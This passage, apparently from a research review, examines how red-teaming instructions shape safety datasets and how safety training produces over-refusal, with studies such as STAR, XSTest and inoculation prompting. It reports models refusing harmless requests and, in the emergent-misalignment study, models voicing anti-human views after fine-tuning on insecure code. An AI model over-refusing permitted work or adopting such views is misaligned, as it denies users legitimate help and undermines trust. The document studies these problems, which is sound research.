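- for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both

One writer might be told to use the model for entertainment and get it to express a stereotype about Hispanic women. In January 2024, 225 paid writers wrote 8,360 dialogues from instructions like this.

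Random assignment lets researchers see which parts of an instruction matter. The researchers found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes. Combinations of race and gender did matter, and the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. An open instruction would probably have produced too few attacks on each combination for the researchers to notice this.

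To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 dialogues from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software grouped the dialogues into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers named the theme of each. These are some of the clusters, as shares of each source:

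| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medical and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | under 1% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| The source's three largest themes | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |

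STAR's largest themes are the ones its writers were asked to cover. The researchers conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The bottom row is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that structured instructions give broader coverage either. The paper describes STAR's dialogues as less clustered than the others in one place and similarly clustered in another, and the counts fit the second description better. The template let the company control where the dialogues clustered.

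Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers used existing datasets rather than giving similar writers different instructions. The writers, models and pay also differed. DEF CON's instructions may not have been very open-ended. Its dataset has 359 dialogues about maths, compared with one in STAR's sample, and it seems more likely that writers were set a maths challenge than that they chose the topic freely.

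None of the three red-teaming datasets looked much like the flagged conversations, which were mostly about advice, software and refusals. Users flag responses that annoy them and have little reason to flag help they wanted with a crime, so the difference may not mean that red-teamers neglect the failures people actually meet.

Templates also have drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters because people can only keep so many requirements in mind, and they warn that templates may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A policy with 20 rules, three levels of adversariality and six uses gives 360 combinations, so 8,360 dialogues would provide about 23 of each. The full set would be plenty for comparing rules with each other, but 23 dialogues are too few to measure how the model behaves in each combination.

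### Who judges an attack on a group

When an instruction names a target group, someone has to decide whether the reply harmed that group. STAR normally had members of the group decide, and also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Members said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

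The paper gives the combined rate for members as 45%, but its text gives 30% for outsiders while its table gives 39%. Outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately, so their combined rate should also be about 41%. The gap between members and outsiders is therefore probably around five percentage points, not the 15 points implied by the text.

Members were more likely than outsiders to mark indirect references and "positive" stereotypes as violations. Outsiders were more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and more likely to pass a reply because it included a disclaimer. Without members' ratings, a company might train its model to add disclaimers but keep producing the stereotypes.

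Members of a group wrote about half of the attacks on it, and matching made no significant difference to how often the attacks themselves succeeded. Members might still have raised subjects outsiders wouldn't have thought of, as Kim and colleagues' participants were well placed to do, but success rates don't measure that.

### How instructions vary in practice

STAR is one design among many. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that relied on software. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself:

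- how specifically it names a risk
- its length, from one line to several hundred words
- whether it includes examples
- whether it defines harm

The other nine concern the exercise around it:

- the expertise required
- the system under attack and how people reach it
- what is forbidden
- whether the same person attacks, judges and reports
- how the organisers judge success
- the format of the results
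- limits on time or on the number of attempts
- whether people work at the same time
- what they receive for it

Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can differ in almost every respect. Exercises with human attackers commonly seem to name the harms to look for. Of the 26 that the researchers classified, 21 named particular kinds of harm and five left the choice open. Many reports don't publish their instructions, and some don't describe them at all.

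### Forty-five versions of five instructions

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST (the text that Kim and colleagues used), the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for each of three risks at each of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version, and the researchers used them against five models. After removing failed responses, they had 20,812 results. Another model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

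Success rates were lowest at the middle level of detail:

| Risk | Named broadly | Named more narrowly | With one specific request added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Attack success recovered at the most specific level of instruction only for psychological harm. For the other two risks, attacks succeeded less often as instructions became more detailed. The researchers suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers a model's safeguards, while a broad instruction lets the attacker look for weaker spots.

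But the subject also changed from level to level. Under "loss of autonomy", the narrower harm was copyright infringement, and the specific request was for a long passage from a novel. A model that is better at protecting copyright than at respecting users' decisions would produce the same downward trend, even if the level of detail made no difference.

The other comparisons concern how the instructions were written. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The researchers think this is because an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition draws a boundary and may prompt a refusal. Short instructions (18.0%) and long ones (19.2%) had higher success rates than medium-length ones (14.9%).

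That is plausible, but nobody assigned examples or definitions at random, because they came with the original five instructions. Only Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's had examples, and only Meta's and the AI Security Institute's had definitions. Perhaps neither feature mattered and Anthropic's instruction simply worked better. If it succeeded 28% of the time and each of the others succeeded 15% of the time, then with equal numbers of attacks the averages would be 21.5% with examples and 15% without, and 15% with definitions and 19.3% without. Those are all within about half a point of the real results, so both findings might only reflect the success of Anthropic's instruction. Feffer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the five instructions in their statistical model, but they acknowledge that this may not be enough.

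To compare the influence of the instructions with that of the model under attack, they used the same statistical model to estimate how much the log-odds of success typically varied. The standard deviation was 0.214 between risks and 0.273 between target models, and

e^0.214 ≈ 1.24 and e^0.273 ≈ 1.31

A typical change in the risk named in the instruction multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed, these changes would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of risk therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. The estimates rest on only three risks and five models, and a wider range of either could change the comparison. The whole statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation.

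The main results held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. But no people took part in the attacks, and the percentages may not carry over to human red-teamers, who get bored, avoid subjects that upset them and think about their pay. All the main scores also depend on a single model's judgement.

Success rate is also a poor measure of training data. Attackers who are given examples might succeed more often because they keep repeating one attack that works, and their data would then cover fewer situations. In the benchmark experiments, examples did make people's writing less varied. A failed attack can also be useful, because it shows developers a request that the model already handles well.

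### Harms that no instruction named

Suppose a company asks writers to look for privacy failures in its assistant, and its instructions mention email accounts and private messages but not hidden trackers. The number of successful attacks involving a harm depends on how often writers try it as well as how often the model mishandles it, as in the earlier example of privacy and fraud. If no writer thinks of trackers, the company will find no failures involving them, whether the model mishandles 1% of such requests or all of them.

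A few attempts aren't much better than none. If a model withstands m comparable attacks, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result (at the usual 95% level) is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

STAR's sample contained seven dialogues in the cluster about personal and financial data, and DEF CON's contained 494. A model that withstood all seven might still mishandle up to 35% of such requests, compared with a limit of about 0.6% for one that withstood all 494. Readers could not tell these cases apart from a report that contains only the statement "no privacy failures found". Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", which is right for narrow instructions. An open instruction prescribes no particular harms, so its coverage depends on what writers happened to try, and only a count of attempts can show that.

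When developers pair attacks with good replies for training, the data has no example of a good reply to harms that no writer raised. The model has to extend what it learned from other requests. An assistant that has learned not to help people break into email accounts might also refuse to help someone hide a tracker in a partner's car, but the data wouldn't show whether it would. Similarly, Anthropic's dataset lacks requests for malicious code, so it provides little evidence of how Anthropic's models would have handled them.

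Instructions also limit the form of an attack. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, most of them doctoral students. Nineteen worked on single messages, which leaves out harms that develop over a conversation, as when a user gradually reveals that the phone he wants to unlock belongs to his ex.

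Ten of the 22 used other people's datasets unchanged, and so inherited their choice of harms. If a dataset of successful attacks contains nothing about stalking, a developer who downloads it can't tell whether the original model handled stalking well or was never asked about it.

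## How models turn patterns in safety data into over-refusal

Safety training shows a model which prompts to refuse, but the model has to work out what those prompts have in common. Suppose a company trains one on these 200 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Number | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, begins "How do I make" | How do I make a pipe bomb? | 95 | Refusal |
| Harmless, begins "How do I make" | How do I make pancakes? | 5 | Answer |
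| Harmful, other wording | Write a threatening letter to my neighbour. | 5 | Refusal |
| Harmless, other wording | Explain how tides work. | 95 | Answer |

A model that refuses every prompt beginning "How do I make" is right about 190 of the 200. The rule the company wants is right about all 200, but applying it requires knowing what is dangerous to make, and the two rules give different answers on only ten prompts. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Annotation artifacts such as the word "nobody" can also lead to it.

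The shortcut would score 95% on test prompts from the same packet. But if 990 of every 1,000 users who type "How do I make" want something harmless, the model will refuse all 990. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A real model has already learned a lot about bombs and pancakes, so it would probably end up with some mixture of the two rules.

### Measuring over-refusal

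Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, with some help from GPT-4. One kind asks about killing a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program. They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, about killing a person for instance, and judged every reply by hand. These were the results on the harmless questions:

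| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 10% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 2% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions supplied before each conversation) refused outright 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as sports and video games. GPT-4 mostly refused questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

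Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. They inferred this from models' replies and didn't examine any training data. Their results show that training alone doesn't explain the refusals, because removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's outright refusals by more than half without changing the trained model.

Newer open models still over-refuse. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some tests, but also makes models decline harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues gave three models standard safety training and measured how many harmless but suspicious-looking prompts the models refused.

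| Test | Prompts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 27% | 34% | 21% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | 28% | 66% | 41% |
| OKTest | 300 | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | 25% | 20% | 15% |

The larger Qwen model refused 13% of prompts on one test and 66% on another, so an over-refusal rate means little without the name of the test. The researchers trained these small models themselves, so the figures reflect how the models were trained and don't show how often today's leading assistants over-refuse.

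### How refusal spreads between prompts

Training on one prompt changes a model's parameters, and therefore its replies to other prompts. Lu and colleagues describe the spread with the approximation

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the training prompt, x′ is another prompt, and K measures how far the two depend on the same parameters in the same way.

In a simple model that adds up one weight for each feature of a prompt, K is the number of features two prompts share. Suppose "How do I kill my neighbour?" has two features, the phrase "How do I kill" and a human target. A training step that adds 0.1 to each of these features' weights raises that prompt's refusal score by 0.2. It also raises the score of "How do I kill a Python process?" by 0.1, because that prompt shares only the phrase.

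For the real models, Lu and colleagues used 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. They estimated K for the first word of the reply, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between harmful prompts and lookalikes stayed high throughout safety training, and refusals of both rose together. In the smallest model, the estimated chance of refusing an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% during training.

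They then tested whether similarity was the cause. Before safety training, they added a stage that taught each model to represent 500 harmful prompts differently from XSTest's 250 harmless ones. This reduced both K and over-refusal. The larger Qwen model's refusals dropped from 34% to 7% on XSTest and from 66% to 29% on OR-Bench, with almost no change in how safely it handled harmful prompts. The drop on XSTest was expected because the model had trained on those prompts, but it hadn't seen OR-Bench. Adding XSTest's prompts to the ordinary safety training instead left OR-Bench refusals at 47%.

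This is fairly good evidence that refusal spreads through similarity, though the extra stage changed other things too. In comparisons with models that had skipped the stage, a language model judge preferred the two larger models' general replies only about 46% of the time.

### Harmless words in harmful prompts

A harmful prompt usually contains plenty of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video. The phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but the model sees them followed by a refusal. The paper calls such phrases refusal triggers.

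To extract them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one "legally and securely". They kept a cleaned prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original.

Training minimised a weighted sum:

α × (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

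The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused the cleaned prompts, before and after this training.

| Version of the prompt | Before | After, refusals only (α = 1) | After, mixed data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Reworded, same content | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| One element may go | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Any elements may go | 2% | 96% | 45% |

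The α = 1 column shows little about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals will refuse nearly anything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals fell as the wording moved away from the harmful original, though a 45% refusal rate is still very high for harmless requests.

The pattern was less clear in Llama 2, which was trained with a variant of the method. Before this training, it already refused 22% of the cleaned prompts but only 3% of the most distant versions. The training raised refusal rates by 45 to 50 percentage points for the three closest versions and by 29 for the most distant, so the effect weakened only at the greatest distance.

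Xue and colleagues also looked inside Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. A model represents a prompt as a list of numbers at each of its layers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged this similarity over the layers from the 15th onward, and compared prompts from Koala, a set of ordinary requests, with their 5 to 20 nearest triggers. On average, the Koala prompts that the model refused lay closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

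That closeness fits the theory but doesn't prove it. At the end of a prompt, the later layers probably carry information about the coming reply, so two prompts could look alike there because the model is about to refuse both. The closeness would then be a result of the refusal.

Changing the training data is a better test. When the harmless half of the data was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, Llama 3 refused 57% of Koala prompts. With 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers, it refused 21%. When the researchers built the harmless data from the second and third rewordings, refusals rose to 55% and 60%. Closeness to the harmful prompts evidently mattered much more than quantity. The drop in refusals came with weaker safety, as attacks on one safety test succeeded 8% of the time, up from 1.4%. The paper says its method brought refusals below the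 level before training, but for Koala that level was 5%, so the 21% was an increase.

Triggers may not fully explain the over-refusal. The Alpaca-trained model also refused 96% of primary-school maths problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests. Xue and colleagues point to words with a dangerous double meaning, such as "inject" and "drop" in database code, but this doesn't explain why the model refused maths problems. The model may have learned to tell the two training sets apart, answering anything that looked like Alpaca data and refusing the rest. The matched prompts would have removed that shortcut, because they differ from the harmful prompts in little except the harm.

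### Apologising first

The form of the reply can also make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four models with no previous safety training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. Only the form of the replies to the harmful prompts varied. The table shows how many harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest each model then answered.

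| Model | Statement only | Reason only | Statement, then reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 76% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 71% | 47% |

Dropping the stock statement helped every model and reduced safety only slightly. On one test of harmful requests, the reason-only models complied 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the others, and on a second test there was no consistent difference. Length doesn't explain the gain, which remained when the researchers cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the stock statement.

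Reasons worked better when they named the act. Llama answered 75% of the harmless prompts when the reasons were specific, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 63% when they were generic, such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

The opening of the safety responses caused much of the over-refusal, even when it had nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 71% with reasons alone and 39% with the usual apology. Only the safety examples had this opening, so the model could probably learn to produce it, followed by a warning, whenever a prompt contained risky-looking words. With fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, Llama answered 55%.

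In another experiment, the researchers deliberately created a shortcut by attaching the refusal statement only to replies whose prompts contained a chosen word. These made up about 51 of the 256 replies, and the rest gave only reasons. The researchers tested 50 harmless prompts for each of five words. The middle column below shows the average for the four models that had the statement attached to a different word.

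| Word in the prompt | Answered, no statement | Answered, statement tied to another word | Answered, statement tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 66% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 89% | 72% |

For "drug", "steal" and "shoot", the model became more cautious only about the chosen word. But for "money", most of the fall occurred regardless of which word had the statement. The remaining 6 points amount to three prompts out of 50.

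Kim and Kim also blanked out parts of harmless prompts to see which part most affected Llama's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. Judging by hand, they found that this part was relevant to the request's meaning in 150 of 153 prompts for the reason-only model, but in only 17 for the model that apologised first. In that second model, the most influential part was a risky-sounding word in 88 prompts and something unimportant in 48. The difference between the models is too large for a few doubtful judgements to matter.

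### Where the cues came from

These studies show that models learn cues in their training data, but not that instructions to human writers put the cues there. Much of the text didn't come directly from human writers.

| Study | Harmful prompts | Replies to them |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | An existing dataset, with no account of who wrote it | From the same dataset |
| Lu and colleagues | Written by people for Anthropic's red-teaming project | Generated by GPT-4o |
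| Kim and Kim | An existing dataset, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | Rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B |

The pattern Kim and Kim studied was already in the original dataset, where 1,922 of 2,163 replies refused first and then explained. Their experiments don't show why. They do show that, when a machine writes the replies, its instructions can affect how often a model trained on those replies refuses. Kim and Kim gave Llama 3.3 different instructions for rewriting the replies, got different replies, and trained models that refused at different rates. Human writers would follow such instructions less uniformly.

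The benchmark experiments show that the examples and tasks given to human writers leave patterns in what they write, and the over-refusal studies show that models learn patterns from their training data. It's reasonable to infer that the instructions writers receive can affect how models behave, but none of the three studies tested this by giving writers different instruction packets and comparing the resulting models.

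Some over-refusal would probably occur whatever instructions the writers received. Lu and colleagues trace the similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes to the models' original training on general text, before any training on safety data. Stock apologies were also not the only cause of the evasive replies from Anthropic's 2022 models.

### When the request is visible

A model can also learn different things from the same reply depending on whether the training text includes the request behind it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models also became more likely to express anti-human views when answering unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. But Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) recount in *Inoculation Prompting* that this broader change didn't appear when the training prompts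 gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code.

The educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. Tan and colleagues also found that these models sometimes gave misaligned answers if a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, though the same prompt had no such effect on the original model. So the stated purpose seems to have confined the broader lesson to a particular context without removing it.

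Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always respond in Spanish", the model replied in English capitals 75% of the time under one neutral test prompt and 35% under another. Without that instruction in training, it did so 1% to 2% of the time.

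The likely explanation is that an instruction makes the reply less surprising. When a model gives the correct next word a probability p, the push to raise that word's score is proportional to

1 − p

Suppose a model would start a response in Spanish 1% of the time unprompted and 95% of the time when told to. Training it to start in Spanish exerts a push of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction greatly reduces the pressure on the model's general habits. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, though. A placebo instruction about writing code for users, which didn't mention errors, failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

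Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) come closer to the problem of shortcuts in safety data in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same idea. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or worse. The model did badly on reviews with the opposite pattern, as one would expect if it had learned the shortcut. When they added a sentence to the training prompts saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. A sentence that named the wrong category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

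If the 60-word cap in the hypothetical privacy dataset had stayed in the training text, the model could have learned to be brief only when given a cap. Without it, the model may learn to answer such people briefly by default. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses this effect deliberately, removing the written policy from the training text so that the model learns to follow it unprompted. A company that discards its instruction packet creates the same effect for every instruction in it, including those meant only for the writers.

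None of these experiments trained a model on a real packet, and keeping one might do less than the results suggest. The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that it became much less effective when they changed "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if". In two of six models, it also increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. Much of a packet also doesn't describe the pattern it causes. A note that writers earned $0.50 per accepted prompt wouldn't lead a model to predict a thousand variations on one sentence, so it would probably work no better than the placebo.

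## How to detect skew

A company can start looking for skew before it trains anything, because some kinds show up in a simple word count. Working out whether the instruction packet caused the skew takes more effort. These five tests are ordered roughly from the easiest to the strongest.

| Test | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare wording | The packet and the data | Phrases copied from the examples | Copied subjects, and habits that no example showed |
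| Test single words | Labelled data | Words that give away the label | Clues that depend on several words together |
| Hide the prompt | A reward model | Choices that depend on the reply alone | Skew in the prompts |
| Describe the preferences | Pairs of replies, with the choices | Rewarded habits that nobody thought to look for | Why annotators rewarded them |
| Assign packets at random | Several packets and new data | The effect of the packet | Faults that all the packets share |

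### Comparing the packet with the data

Parmar and colleagues counted copied phrases in benchmarks, and the same method works on safety data. They recommend counting these phrases while the data is still being collected, and checking whether a model's test scores depend on such patterns.

Counting how often a phrase appears is useful only if there is a baseline to compare it with. Suppose the packet's example contains the phrase "without her knowing", and 12% of the collected prompts contain it too. That is weak evidence of copying if 10% of real users' privacy requests contain the phrase, and strong evidence if only 1% do. A company with no users yet could instead compare prompts from writers who saw different examples.

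A person can tag 200 random prompts by victim and method in an afternoon, which can reveal copied subjects that word counts don't. If 80 of the prompts concern partners or ex-partners, the share in the whole dataset is probably between 33% and 47%. That's precise enough to show a problem if the company wanted a broad range of privacy violations.

### Testing single words

Some words give away the label without having come from the packet. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple test for them. If n items contain a phrase, and a share p̂ of those items have a particular label, then

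z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share one would expect if the phrase carried no information. The result is the distance between p̂ and p₀ in standard errors.

Suppose "without him knowing" occurs in 400 prompts, and reviewers labelled 90% of them "refuse", compared with 50% of all prompts in the dataset. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, so z = (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.025 = 16.

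For a single phrase, a z of 3 would already be notable. But anyone who tests thousands of words will find some that reach 3 by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, the dataset of captions, and used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With their error rate of 1%, a word needs a z of about 5. When the base rate is 50%, a phrase reaches that level if its share is at least

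0.5 + 5 / (2√n)

The threshold for the share of prompts containing a phrase that have the same label is 62.5% if the phrase occurs 400 times and 52.5% if it occurs 10,000 times. A phrase that occurs fewer than 25 times can't reach the threshold, even if every prompt containing it has the same label.

Ranking words by how reliably they predict a label highlights extreme cases such as "nobody". The z-test also detects common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-scores for neutral captions were "for" and "to".

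Models seem to learn these slight leanings too. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time and left the rest of the input blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-z words did. The difference was only 2 points for a model trained on a much smaller dataset. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in ordinary sentences.

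Collecting more data with the same packet doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who thinks of items without any bias, but discards a fraction r of those in which the phrase goes with the "wrong" label and thinks of another. The phrase's share then settles at

1 / (2 − r)

however large the dataset grows. To produce the 90% in the example, writers would have to discard about 89% of the harmless prompts they thought of that contained "without him knowing". A larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect. Nor does adding writers remove habits that the instructions gave to everyone.

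A high z can also reflect real harm. "Pipe bomb" might score 16 as well, because most people who ask how to make one shouldn't get an answer. Gardner and colleagues would call both correlations spurious. They argue that no single word should determine the label in a test of language understanding, since even "amazing" can appear in a scathing film review. That standard is too strict for judging safety data, where some words are evidence of danger.

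A matched set of harmless prompts helps to separate the two cases. Each pair differs only in the phrase:

- "How do I plan a party for my roommate without him knowing?"
- "How do I plan a party for my roommate?"

If a trained model refuses the first prompt more often than the second, it is relying on the phrase. The company should also check how often real users use the phrase harmlessly. If they usually do, the 90% came from how the company collected its prompts. If they rarely do, much of the correlation is real, though the model should still answer the history student who asks about pipe bombs.

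The formula also assumes that the 400 prompts are independent, which is doubtful when a few people write most of a dataset. If ten writers each submitted 40 near-copies of one sentence, the data are closer to ten observations than 400, and z falls from 16 to about 2.5.

### Hiding the prompt

For preference data, the partial-input baseline is a reward model that is given the two replies but not the prompt. If the replies appear in random order, guessing is right half the time. If the model does much better than that, something in the replies predicts the choice regardless of what the user asked. *RRM* (2024) gives length and format as typical examples, and reports that ordinary training does not reliably separate them from preferences that depend on the prompt.

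A company can run a similar check on a reward model it has already trained. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the problem statement from reasoning tasks and found that the scores barely changed. Changing numbers in the solution or breaking up its steps had a much larger effect. The scores apparently reflected whether a solution was internally consistent and depended little on whether it answered the question. Nobody has shown that the same is true of safety comparisons.

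Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. It widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, but that gap can grow just because the model has learned to tell the replies apart, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They split each reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. In toy examples, the prompt-free part captured the model's bias towards features of the reply. A company could therefore start by reading the comparisons where the prompt-free parts of the two rewards differ most.

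A model can score well without seeing the prompt even when the data isn't skewed, because replies often reveal what the user asked. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that adding the prompt to their representation of the replies didn't help predict annotators' choices. They suspect that replies such as "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already contain the prompt's important details. A refusal such as "I can't help you get into someone else's account" also reveals the request.

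A stricter test keeps the same two replies and changes the prompt so that the better reply changes too. For example, one reply could be a refusal and the other an explanation of how to reset an email password. The refusal is better if the user wants to get into an ex's account, and the explanation is better if the user has forgotten their own password. If a reward model scores the refusal higher both times, its ranking doesn't depend on whose account it is. A few dozen handwritten cases like this would be enough to expose a serious problem.

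### Describing what a dataset rewards

The tests so far work best when someone already suspects a particular phrase or habit. Movva and colleagues developed a way to search preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert each reply in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

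A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another model applies it to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature better than chance. Finally, they estimate

Pr(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is now the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and σ is the same function as in reward model training. From β they calculate how much the feature changes a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

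The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the safety-related results. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots, PKU-SafeRLHF is another safety dataset, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference data.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
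| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Is brief, with no explanation or guidance | −28 | 16% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

A developer who merges these datasets would train a model on opposite answers to the same question. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one reply correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

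The Anthropic results show that an average can hide skew. Deflecting lost overall, so nobody could have predicted from this table that the assistant would become evasive. The dataset mixes helpfulness comparisons with red-teaming ones, and deflecting a request for a recipe is different from deflecting a request for a weapon. A company should therefore run the analysis separately for each packet.

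Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences annotators express from those a dataset could measure, which depend only on how the replies in each pair differ. If no pair contrasts a flat refusal with an explained one, annotators can't show which they prefer. This part of the method needs no labels, so a company could find that gap before paying for them.

There is reasonable evidence that the features are meaningful. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. But a feature can predict a choice without causing it. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators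 rejected these replies because the sustainability advice was irrelevant, rather than out of hostility to the environment. Users had asked about things like formal outfits or building a website.

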